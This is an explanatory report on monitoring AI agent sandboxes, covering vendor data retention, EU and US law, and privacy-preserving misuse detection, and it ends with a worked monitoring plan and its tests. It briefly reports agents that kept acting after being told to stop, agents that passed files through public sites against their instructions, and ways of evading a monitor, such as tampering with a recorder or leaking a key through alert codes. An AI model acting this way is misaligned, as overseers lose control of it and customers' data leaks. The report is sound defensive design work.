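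The rule was unpopular, as Anthropic had expected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that it overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

Regulated companies may have to notify clients, change contracts and arrange audits whenever another company starts storing their data. Rules may also limit who can see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer won't have the necessary clearance. Customers told Anthropic that if a person had to examine a flag, it should be one of their own employees.

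Anthropic now temporarily lets eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR), while it and OpenAI introduce systems that detect patterns without their staff reading the content. Retaining data for 30 days is still the default, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception, so the headline on Willing's article overstates the change. Consumers have gained nothing from the change. Axios notes that OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to Free, Plus, Go or Pro accounts.

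### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including automated scanning that no person reviews. An operator needs one of six lawful bases for such scanning.

Consent is a poor legal basis for security monitoring. People must be able to withdraw it freely, which a malicious user would do at once, and the people whose data is in a user's mailbox never gave it. Most operators would rely on legitimate interests instead. That basis requires a lawful interest, processing that is necessary to serve it, and a judgement that the rights of the people affected don't outweigh it. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate.

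Necessity is usually the hardest requirement to meet. If a list of connections would reveal an attack just as well, the operator can't justify storing their contents. The related principle of data minimisation limits collection to what is needed for the purpose, and other principles restrict reuse and storage time. Before using logs kept to catch intruders to train a model, an operator would therefore need to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or find a separate legal basis.

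Article 9 requires an additional justification for processing health data and some other sensitive categories, and legitimate interests doesn't qualify. A user can give explicit consent for their own medical records but not for a client's. Metadata can fall into these categories too. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even if the medicines didn't need a prescription. By the same reasoning, a log entry linking a named user to a cancer clinic might be health data.

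The GDPR also divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to process data, and processors, which act on a controller's instructions. If an accounting firm runs an agent on its clients' records, the firm is normally the controller, and the AI company hosting the sandbox is a processor. A processor has to secure its systems, so some monitoring is part of its job. But if the AI company searches all its customers' sessions for misuse under its own policies, it is setting its own purpose and probably becomes a controller for that search. It then needs its own lawful basis and must normally inform the people concerned, except third parties who would be disproportionately hard to reach. For a consumer product such as a personal dot, the AI company is the controller from the start.

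A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to be high-risk. The assessment describes the processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. European regulators' guidance lists nine warning signs, including systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale, new technology and vulnerable people, such as employees. Two are usually enough to require an assessment, and content monitoring of agent sandboxes could easily have four. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead.

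### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires some logging, but it doesn't give operators a simple legal reason to record everything. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act doesn't require recording the full contents of every network connection. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

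The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these duties. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, the starting date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

A general coding agent isn't normally high-risk under the Act, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be. The monitor might be high-risk too, because the Act's list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. A detector that only looks for stolen credentials probably isn't covered, but it probably would be if the employer also used its scores in performance reviews.

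### What employers may read

In the leading European case, a Romanian employer asked an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week. It then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée and his brother, and dismissed him for using the account privately, which he knew company rules forbade. In September 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

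*Bărbulescu v. Romania* gives national courts six things to examine. They apply fairly directly to an employer that runs agents for its staff:

| Test in the judgment | What it would mean for an agent sandbox |
|---|---|
| Did the employee know in advance about the monitoring and its nature? | A notice that says whether the employer reads contents, or only records connections |
| How far did it go, for how long, and who saw the results? | Limits on which sessions it covers, how long records last and who can open them |
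| Did the employer have legitimate reasons? | A specific risk, with stronger reasons needed for reading contents |
| Would something less intrusive have worked? | Connection logs or automated checks before a person reads a conversation |
| What happened to the employee as a result? | Fixing a leaked password is easier to justify than a dismissal |
| Were there adequate safeguards? | No access to contents unless the employee had notice that this could happen |

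Employees keep some right to privacy even when their employer bans private use. Bărbulescu's employer had such a ban, and the court said that workplace instructions can't reduce an employee's private social life to zero. The line between private and professional is even less clear with agents, because an employee might connect a calendar that contains both board meetings and a child's hospital appointments.

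The judgment binds states, not companies, so employees enforce it through national law, which may add requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council normally has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

American employers usually have more freedom. They often rely on consent given through a workplace policy, and some states require notice. Since 2022, New York has required employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

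### US communications law

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications in transit, but it has two exceptions that matter to operators. A provider of a communications service may intercept messages in the normal course of business if this is a necessary part of providing the service or protects the provider's rights or property. Interception is also lawful if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another wrong. Users can consent by agreeing to a contract that clearly describes the monitoring.

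Courts have disagreed about what counts as a provider's ordinary business. In a 2013 case about Gmail, a federal judge in California let claims against Google proceed because delivering email didn't require scanning it for advertising. The judge also declined to assume that people without Gmail accounts had agreed to the scanning by emailing someone who had one. A few months later, another judge in the same court took a broader view of Google's ordinary business. The scanning in the Gmail case was automated, so an operator can't assume that monitoring is legally safe just because no employee reads the traffic.

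The Stored Communications Act covers messages after they arrive. Its ban on unauthorised access doesn't apply to a service provider accessing messages it stores, so operators have wide freedom to look at them internally. A provider that serves the public generally can't disclose the contents to anyone else without consent or a specific exception, such as an emergency involving a risk of death. This restriction doesn't apply to an employer's internal system, which isn't a service to the public. The restriction is also weaker for metadata, which a provider may often give to private parties voluntarily.

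Both laws predate chatbots. It isn't settled whether an AI company provides a communications service when its user exchanges messages only with a model. The answer may differ for a hosted agent that sends email.

The rules are stricter for child sexual abuse material. A US provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 it has also had to preserve the reported content for a year. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material, but many do. OpenAI scans images and files that customers send to its API. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even for customers with ZDR. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* presents this in a footnote as an exception to OpenAI's promise that staff can't review customer content.

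### One operator that decrypts everything

Suppose an American company hosts agents for business customers in Europe and the US. Its proxy decrypts every connection by default and stores the contents for 30 days. Classifiers search the contents for misuse and flag sessions, which staff then open. The contract mentions "security monitoring" without giving details.

In Europe, the company's lawyer would argue that the company can't know in advance which connection will matter. An agent can leak data through a site it has permission to use, and the incidents of 2026 harmed outsiders who had no other protection. A lawyer for the users would reply that other sandboxes already decrypt only the connections that need detailed checks. If one product can protect its users without decrypting their connection to a clinic, it is hard to argue that decrypting every connection is necessary.

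The second argument seems stronger, particularly for storage. Checking a request in memory and discarding it immediately might be proportionate on some routes, but keeping 30 days of everyone's decrypted mail needs a much better reason. Even then, Article 9 could be an obstacle, because the mail will contain health data about people the company has never dealt with.

The lawyers would also disagree about the company's role. If it calls itself a processor, its customers' instructions must cover the decryption, and two words in a contract are unlikely to be enough. If it is a controller, it must justify the monitoring itself and should have completed an impact assessment before turning it on. A customer whose employees use the agents can't give them the notice that *Bărbulescu* requires if it doesn't know that the proxy reads everything.

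Under US federal law, the company's position is better. It could argue that the customer consented, that the proxy is one end of each connection, and that the monitoring protects the company's property. An opponent would reply that nobody would understand from the words "security monitoring" that the company decrypts everything. They could also challenge the property argument, because the exception protects the provider's own rights and property, and much of the monitoring is meant to protect other companies from the agent. The company might answer that it could be sued if an agent broke into a hospital from its servers. No court has clearly settled this for AI agents.

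State law could change the result. California generally requires the consent of everyone involved in a confidential communication. Lawyers might disagree about whether an agent fetching a message from a mailbox is a new exchange between the user's software and the mail server, which needs only the user's consent, or whether the message's author still has a claim.

The company's contractual right to reuse the data could also matter. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California allowed a claim over Google's AI software for call centres to proceed, partly because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models. Under that approach, a company that reserves the right to train on decrypted traffic, even if it never does, is in a weaker position than one that has given up that right.

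A company that decrypts everything will also find more evidence of crime. It has no duty to search for child abuse images, but once a reviewer recognises one, the company must report it and preserve it for a year. The same reviewer may find evidence of tax fraud or a threat of violence, which fall under different disclosure rules. A company that records only host names would seldom have to decide whether to report or disclose what it finds.

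## Detecting misuse without showing user content to staff

An operator that keeps only host names has little to lose in a breach or hand over to a court, but it can miss an attack spread over several sessions. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes one such attack from a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations, divided the tasks among several AI agents, and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

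In an invented example, someone has an agent list a company's public servers on Monday. On Wednesday, a second account has an agent test whether an access token works on one of them, and on Friday a third account uses the same token to download files. A system administrator might do any of these things on an ordinary day. The three actions look like an attack only when taken together, so the operator has to keep some record from Monday until Friday. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something over time. But users want the operator to keep nothing that its staff could read.

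### Keeping less, and keeping it unreadable

The simplest measure is to collect fewer fields. The operator could keep the account, the time and the host names, and drop commands, file names and contents. It could then still link the three sessions, because they all contacted the same company. But a curious employee could still see that another user's agent had contacted a cancer clinic, and the operator would miss the stolen token if the attacker used it on a different company's server each time.

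Redaction keeps more of the text but removes sensitive details before storage. *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* describes a model OpenAI has released, with downloadable weights, that finds and masks personal information in text. Access tokens are fairly easy to find, but people's identities are harder to hide. According to International Business Times, OpenAI told the news site 404 Media that the filter it uses before contractors read ChatGPT conversations can miss unusual details, particularly in shorter conversations. A message about "the only surgeon in our town" would identify that person to people who live there, even without a name.

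If the operator replaces every token with the word "secret", it also loses the link between Wednesday and Friday. A keyed hash preserves that link because the same token always gives the same value, and nobody without the key can test guesses. Both sessions might then contain the value 7f3a, and the operator can connect them without storing the token. But hashing a user's identifier links that person's sessions in the same way. A month of activity under one pseudonym may be enough to identify the user, and under the GDPR that activity is still personal data for an operator that holds the key.

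Encryption lets the operator store the full text while the customer controls access to it. In a common arrangement, the operator encrypts each record with a separate data key, then has the customer's key service encrypt that data key with a master key that never leaves the service. To read a record, software must first have the service decrypt its data key. The service can log or refuse the request, and the customer can make the whole archive unreadable by disabling the master key. A thief who copies the disk or an employee who browses it can't read the records. But a monitor has to read them, so the customer must give it permission to use the key.

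### Letting software read what staff cannot

DeepLearning.AI, an education company, notes in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* that a promise that a company's employees can't see the data doesn't cover its systems, because software the company wrote still has to unlock and read it. The customer therefore needs some assurance about what that software does with the text.

A confidential VM can provide part of it. For the three sessions, the process might work like this:

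1. The monitor starts in a confidential VM and obtains an attestation report that identifies its code.
2. The customer's key service compares the report with a list of monitor versions that the customer has approved. If it finds a match, it releases the data keys in a form that only this machine can use.
3. The monitor decrypts the week's records inside the machine and notices the shared token.
4. It sends out an alert in a fixed format and erases the decrypted text.

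The operator's staff can stop this machine but can't read its memory. The customer still has to trust the hardware and the approved code. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks such hardware could replace trust in people with constraints that outsiders can verify, but doubts whether its security assumptions are acceptable. The physical attacks on current processors are a good reason to doubt those assumptions.

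### How much an alert gives away

If only the alert leaves the protected machine, the alert's format limits how much it can disclose. A monitor that reports either "no alert" or one of 10 categories of misuse with one of four severities has 10 × 4 + 1 = 41 possible reports. Each report therefore carries at most log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits, slightly more than the 4.7 bits that a single letter of the alphabet can carry.

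The average falls to about 0.13 bits per report if only 1% of reports are alerts, spread evenly over the 40 combinations. But a single alert reveals far more about the user whose session triggers it, because each combination would occur only once in 4,000 reports. If the operator's staff saw "biological weapons, highest severity" next to the name of a vaccine laboratory, they would infer a great deal, and the alert might be wrong.

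A monitor that reports every 15 minutes sends 96 reports a day, which together can carry up to 514 bits. An attacker who had tampered with the monitor could use the 41 values to encode a 128-bit encryption key and send it out in 24 reports, or six hours. Extra fields make this faster, since an alert that also identifies one session out of 1,024 can carry another 10 bits.

Keeping alerts small therefore protects well against accidental disclosure by the monitor, but poorly against deliberate leaks. Sending reports on a fixed schedule prevents their timing from carrying information. A daily limit on alerts would slow a leak. Sending the customer a copy of every report would make this leak conspicuous, since the customer would see about six hours of almost continuous alerts.

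### Clio and group-level summaries

An operator can reveal less about individuals by reporting only on groups of sessions. The best-known example is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that are too small, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information. An analyst might see what share of conversations were about debugging web applications without seeing any of them.

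Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules. Anthropic removed the network, so someone must have been able to trace the group back to the accounts in it. Once that is possible, users' privacy depends on access controls rather than on the summary.

Clio protects privacy through instructions to a model, minimum group sizes and tests of the results, but it offers no mathematical guarantee. In 2025 a team of mostly Google researchers proposed Urania, which provides one through differential privacy. This method adds enough randomness that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. Urania uses this method to select keywords for each group of conversations, then writes the summary from the keywords instead of the conversations.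 Anthropic has used Clio mainly for research on how people use Claude, including the Economic Index, which it began publishing in February 2025.

Group summaries are a poor way to catch a lone attacker, because the minimum group size set to protect individual users' privacy also hides the attacker. The three sessions in the invented case would probably fall below that minimum. To catch attacks of this kind, OpenAI and Anthropic have since built systems that store the full text and send alerts about individual cases.

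### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19, 2026, for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). PSP compares related interactions, which OpenAI's existing automated checks for these customers judged separately. OpenAI wants to detect both deliberate misuse and agents that exceed their authority, for example by continuing to act after being told to stop.

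The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI also announced a second option, in which it stores the content encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. When the automated system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to take action against the account, but its staff still don't get the content. A customer that wants to appeal investigates with its own records and can choose to share relevant material.

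OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images, which it keeps for manual review, applies here too. The exception is narrow, but it shows that the customer's keys don't prevent OpenAI from making a copy that the customer can't lock, because OpenAI's systems must handle the image in readable form when it arrives. The same is true of prompts, which an ordinary model server has to read to answer.

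The rollout began in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's developer documentation now describes two forms of the service. In ZDR with PSP, customers must set up their own storage. In Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews it unless the law requires this. OpenAI may impose the second form on particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Under it, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review, so an innocent customer's text can be stored without any alert. The documentation's summary of this option doesn't specify who holds the encryption keys.

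OpenAI also promised a technical white paper for September. The documentation refers readers to its Appendix A for details of Private Retention, so the paper exists. Neither the August announcement nor the documentation's summary of the two options explains how automated systems read content that staff can't. They may use an attested monitor of the kind described above. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk listed by the computing association USENIX, considers how encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation could control access to data. The speaker, Sai Deep Tetali, leads OpenAI's Private Stack team. The abstract presents these as technologies to explore, so I would not take it as a description of PSP.

 

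OpenAI is also working on hiding prompts while the model processes them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Prompts and responses stay encrypted except inside attested, isolated hardware. If this becomes common, operators will have to move their safety checks from ordinary servers into the protected hardware.

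### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. The 30-day retention rule for its most capable models still applies, but customers can now store the data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the head of a financial-sector security group says eight of its members helped decide who would hold the data and keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look.

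Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. Anthropic lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. If the software finds something, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which includes a category of harm, a status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not the prompts or responses. Anthropic also gets an alert, Metz reports, but can't open the related data. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

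Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, but in a protected form that the customer's own team can't read directly. A customer therefore probably needs a readable copy in its own logs to look up a flagged transcript. If so, "zero retention" by Anthropic could leave the customer with two copies, one of which its staff can read.

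| Question | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer, according to the August announcement | The customer |
| What does the AI company receive? | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata, without prompts or responses |
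| What does the customer receive? | The full alert | A Safety Case |
| Who investigates? | The customer | The customer, which reports back |
| How does a customer contest an alert? | By appealing, with content if it chooses to share any | By reporting its findings |
| Does it cover the company's hosted agents? | Not through the agents interface | Not automatically, for Claude Managed Agents |

In August, Gogia said the two companies disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the vendor to keep only the alert. EFS brings Anthropic close to OpenAI's position. The remaining differences are mostly practical. Anthropic has described its alerts in more detail, and OpenAI has done more to hide prompts during processing.

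The last row of the table matters most for agent sandboxes because it shows that neither scheme automatically covers the interfaces these companies use to host complete agents for developers. EFS stores what passes between the customer and the model, so, like a trajectory, it may not show what a script did once it started. A sandbox operator could encrypt its own system-call and connection logs under the customer's keys and scan them in a similar way. That would combine the better evidence from outside monitoring with better privacy, but neither company has announced it as part of these products.

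### How an outsider could check

A customer can verify some of these claims without help. If every use of the master key goes through the customer's own key service, the log will show how often the monitor asked for access, and a request at an unexpected time would be a reason to ask questions. But the log can't show what the monitor did with the text after decrypting it. Someone has to examine the code and confirm that the same code is running to find that out.

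The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's protected AI processing for WhatsApp and published the results. It found, for example, that attestation reports were not tied to a particular connection, so an attacker could have presented an old report as a new one. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low severity or informational, and gave its reasons. Customers learn much more from such an audit than from a diagram in an announcement, even if 28 findings may look worse than no audit at all.

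Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design when DeepLearning.AI compared the two schemes, before EFS was available. Gogia thinks verification, not feasibility, is the hard part. Tetali claims in the abstract that technical controls can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. That is true if customers or their auditors can inspect the controls, but a customer that has only the company's account of its encryption is still relying on policy.

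### What stops the categories from growing

A monitor that looks for cyberattacks today could next year look for copyright infringement, or for employees who plan to leave a customer's company, and its alerts would be just as small. OpenAI promises a "narrowly defined" signal, and Anthropic names the kinds of serious misuse it looks for, but DeepLearning.AI notes that neither had disclosed the exact criteria for calling something unsafe.

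Hard-coding the list of categories in attested code would help. If the company added an eleventh category, the monitor's measurement would change, and the customer's key service would withhold the keys until the customer approved the new version. But a company can also widen a category without renaming it. For example, a new classifier could count ordinary penetration testing as "cyberattack, severity 2". The measurement therefore has to include the classifier and its instructions as well as the program around them. Apple publishes each software release for its Private Cloud Compute service in a log that outsiders can inspect, and an AI company could do the same for its monitors.

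This protection slows the company's response to attackers, who change their methods quickly, because thousands of customers have to approve each update. Publishing the classifier also lets attackers practise against it. Tetali lists software updates among the challenges of these designs, along with trust boundaries, appeals and incidents, but the abstract doesn't offer solutions. A reasonable compromise might be to let the company update its detection rules at once but require approval for any change to the alert format or the categories. An auditor could then check whether the new rules had broadened a category. Customers would still have limited bargaining power, since the company could withdraw its best models from anyone who refused an update.

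### Contesting an alert when the accuser can't see the evidence

If PSP wrongly reports a law firm for planning a cyberattack, OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity. The firm can see that its agent was reviewing evidence for a hacking trial, but the quickest way to prove this is to send OpenAI the privileged documents that PSP was meant to keep from its staff. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives beyond this appeal route.

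EFS has a similar weakness in the other direction, because it relies on the customer to review the case and report back. If Anthropic can't see the transcript, it can't tell an honest "false alarm" from a dishonest one. This is a serious problem when the customer, or someone on its security team, is the attacker. It matters little when a thief has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer is then a victim and wants the misuse found. Anthropic can still suspend the account based on the alert alone, but it risks punishing an innocent customer.

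Some of these problems could be fixed without giving staff routine access to user content. The monitor could include a hash of the flagged records in each alert, so that a customer couldn't later submit an edited version. A second monitor, built by someone else, could examine the same records in a protected machine and return its own verdict. For the few cases that remain disputed, an independent reviewer with the right clearance could read the relevant passage and report only a conclusion. The companies' announcements include none of these measures. Each would cost money, and both monitors may make the same mistake.

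### Where the work goes

Gogia says zero data retention relocates the forensic work without removing it. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud providers for storage, access and data transfer. Metz reports that Anthropic expects these fees to be immaterial compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage. The reviewers' time could cost much more. With the error rates assumed earlier, a customer that ran 10,000 sessions a day would receive about 109 alerts, 100 of them false. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 27 hours a day, the work of more than three full-time analysts. Neither company has published a false-alarm rate, so it's unclear whether a real customer should expect one alert a day or a hundred.

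Moving the review to the customer does have advantages. A customer knows which of its employees may test a server, and this kind of knowledge removed many of Snowflake's false alarms. Regulated customers also asked for this arrangement. A large bank can handle the extra work, but a ten-person company with no security team may leave the alerts unread. Then nobody investigates, because the AI company can't open the records.

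The person whose data is in the session may benefit less than the customer. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic can no longer see an employee's messages to an agent, but an alert may lead the employer's security team to read them.

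## A monitoring plan worked through and tested

Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding-agent sessions a day on its customers' private code. Each session runs in its own Firecracker microVM. The company rents entire physical servers, so it controls the host, and it also runs the model. To decide what to record, it can list the events it must detect and then find the least revealing record that would show each one.

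### Which events, and from where

The break-ins and the malicious package of 2026 belong on the list, and so do less dramatic events. Bühler and colleagues mention two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public paste site because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. In the other, agents that couldn't read each other's files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site, although their instructions allowed only local files. None of these agents was attacking anyone, but either action would have been a leak if the data had been a customer's source code.

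The company therefore has to record connections to permitted sites as well as refused ones. InfoQ (2026) warns that a permitted site can become a bridge for an attacker who compromises it. An attacker doesn't need to compromise a site where anyone can open an account. GitLab, which hosts code and runs coding agents for its users, includes such sites in its optional list of recommended sites. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the list covers GitHub's gist pages and every address under s3.amazonaws.com.

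Monitoring at the network boundary covers most of the events, and the company decrypts only connections to sites that accept uploads. It checks conversations at its own model server, which has to read them anyway. Real credentials stay in the proxy, so legitimate programs never need an SSH key stored in the guest. The company can therefore put a decoy key in the guest and treat any attempt to open it as suspicious, though a program that searches every file would also trigger an alert.

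Detecting that attempt requires a recorder in the guest kernel. The recorder applies its rules there and sends out only the matches, so the company doesn't collect a list of the customer's files. The hypervisor checks every five seconds that the recorder is still in place.

| Event | Recorder position | Fields | Retention | Who may look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session starts without its protections | Control service on another machine | Session number, image hash, network settings, recorder status, start and end | 90 days | Operations staff |
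| Data goes to an unexpected site | Network boundary | Session number, time, host name, bytes each way, allowed or refused | 90 days, reduced to totals per host after 30 | Security staff, without the customer's name |
| An agent uploads code or a package to a permitted site | Network boundary, with decryption | Type of operation, keyed hash of the repository name, size, checker's verdict | 30 days | Security staff, without the customer's name |
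| An agent misuses a credential | Network boundary | Credential number, host, operation, result | 90 days | Security staff and the customer |
| A program opens the decoy key or gains root access | Guest kernel | Rule number, program name, time, and a count of connections per minute | 30 days | Security staff |
| An agent alters the guest kernel or its recorder | Hypervisor | Pass or fail for a few fixed memory regions | 90 days | Security staff |
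| An agent attacks the VMM | Host kernel | Firecracker's process number, the unexpected call, time | 90 days | Security staff |
| An agent goes beyond its instructions | Model server | Verdict, and the conversation encrypted under the customer's key | Verdict 30 days, conversation 14 | The customer; company staff only in an emergency |

Security staff need a second person's approval to find out which customer a session number belongs to. With the error rates assumed earlier, a single detector would flag 109 sessions a day, so a second automated check must also flag a session before the customer receives an alert. A small customer without a security team can authorise a company reviewer to open one flagged session.

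### Choosing the fields and the dates

Counts reveal less than names and are of some use for detection. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks. They trained detectors on 57 figures per session, such as the number of files opened and outside addresses contacted. One standard method, XGBoost, ranked an attack above a harmless session about 93% of the time, but only 75% of the time for families of attack it hadn't trained on. That accuracy is too low to justify opening someone's session, so the company keeps only the connection count, which it needs for a later test.

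The same experiment shows how easily a recorder can collect too much. The recorder stored up to 256 bytes of each argument, including data that programs read and wrote, and a sample log contains the beginning of a credentials file. Those credentials were fake, but with the same settings the company would store its customers' real ones.

Keeping records for ninety days would have covered OpenAI's two-month delay in the Medicare case. Keeping conversations for fourteen days would cover an attack spread over a working week and leave another week to investigate. Both periods are judgments, because nobody has published figures on how much shorter retention weakens detection.

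Before the first session, the company tells customers what it records, for how long, which sites it decrypts, and when its staff can read a conversation. Customers must pass this information on to employees who use the agents.

### How much data this produces

King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 kernel events per session, with a default limit of three minutes per session. Real coding tasks take longer. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 of them and found a median of 8.1 minutes. Scaling King's count to that length gives 3,500 × 8.1 / 3, or about 9,450 events per session. This is probably an underestimate, because many of King's sessions must have ended before the three-minute limit.

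The other figures below are assumptions that a real operator should replace with its own measurements:

| Record | Number per session | Size of each | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session status and health checks | 20 | 250 bytes | 50 MB |
| Connections | 50 | 250 bytes | 125 MB |
| Uploads and credential use | 20 | 250 bytes | 50 MB |
| Guest rule matches and counts | 5 | 400 bytes | 20 MB |
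| Encrypted conversation | 1 | 500 KB | 5 GB |
| Not kept: all kernel events | 9,450 | 300 bytes | 28 GB |
| Not kept: decrypted requests to the model | 50 | 250 KB | 125 GB |

The last row is so large because the agent resends the conversation at every turn, which means the company would store the same source code dozens of times.

The plan produces about 5.2 GB a day. Ninety days of the small records and 14 days of conversations come to at most 92 GB. Keeping every kernel event for 90 days would take about 2.5 TB. Both amounts are cheap to store, so cost won't limit what the company keeps, and someone has to set the limits.

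### Counting known actions

The first acceptance test is a script that performs harmless versions of the events in the plan. It contacts a forbidden test site, uploads an empty package to a test registry, opens the decoy key and so on. The company counts how many of these actions appear in the records. If the script performs one kind of action 300 times and the records show all 300, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for that kind is below 1%, provided misses are independent. It needs 300 trials of each kind, because a good overall score could hide a kind of action that the recorder always misses.

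Each event also has to be logged under the right session. King and colleagues tested this by running 30 sessions, three at a time, each with its own tag in its commands, file names and written data. Among 8,240 events, they found 720 tagged lines, all in the correct session's log. The company doesn't store file names, so it would put the tag in the name of a test host instead.

The script should also run during startup and setup. AgentSpy deliberately starts recording only after preparation has finished. GitLab says that in its system, a project's setup script runs outside the sandbox with access to the user's tokens. Three misses out of 300 are a much bigger problem if all three happened in the first second, because an attacker can choose to act then.

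To test privacy, the script creates a file called patient_names.csv that contains a unique phrase. The company then searches all its unencrypted records for the phrase and the file name, and should find neither.

### Measuring losses under load

The loss rate is the number of records discarded divided by the number generated. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured it for four recorders on seven stress tests, with 30 runs of each:

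| Recorder | Loss while compiling the Linux kernel | Loss on the other six tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 30.9% | 90.0% to 98.0% |
| eAudit with signatures added | 9.8% | 29.6% to 52.1% |
| eAudit | 0% | 0.2% to 4.9% |
| Nitro, their own system | 0% | 0.1% to 2.2% |

Compilation is probably the closest of the seven to a coding agent's work. The two systems that added signatures to an existing recorder lost far more data than Nitro, whose designers planned for signatures from the start.

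The test has to run on a machine the same size as the one used for the live service. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), the Sysdig recorder dropped 31% of events on a machine with one processor core and 98.5% on one with 32. The load should also resemble real work. In the AgentCgroup measurements, running software tests took the largest share of the time agents spent on shell commands, and at least 85% of tasks included repeated attempts at the same test. The company could start test suites and package installations in 50 sessions at once, then perform its marked actions during the busiest seconds.

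An average loss rate can be misleading because a single missing record may be the one that matters. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a paper on recording activity on Android phones, notes that one missed connection breaks the chain from a suspicious download to its destination. The company's proxy therefore saves a record of each connection before opening it, and the test should find none of these records missing. The company might accept a 0.1% loss from the guest recorder, provided that its records are numbered so that every gap can be detected.

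Sending fewer records also helps. A version of Nitro that drops records repeated within one second cut the log by about half on ordinary workloads and by 88% on the stress tests.

### Comparing two recorders

The guest recorder counts outgoing connections, and the proxy logs them from another machine. If the guest recorder counts 52 in a minute and the proxy logs 50, two connections may have left by another route or failed before reaching the proxy. If the proxy logs more than the guest recorder counts, the recorder has missed some connections or an agent has tampered with it.

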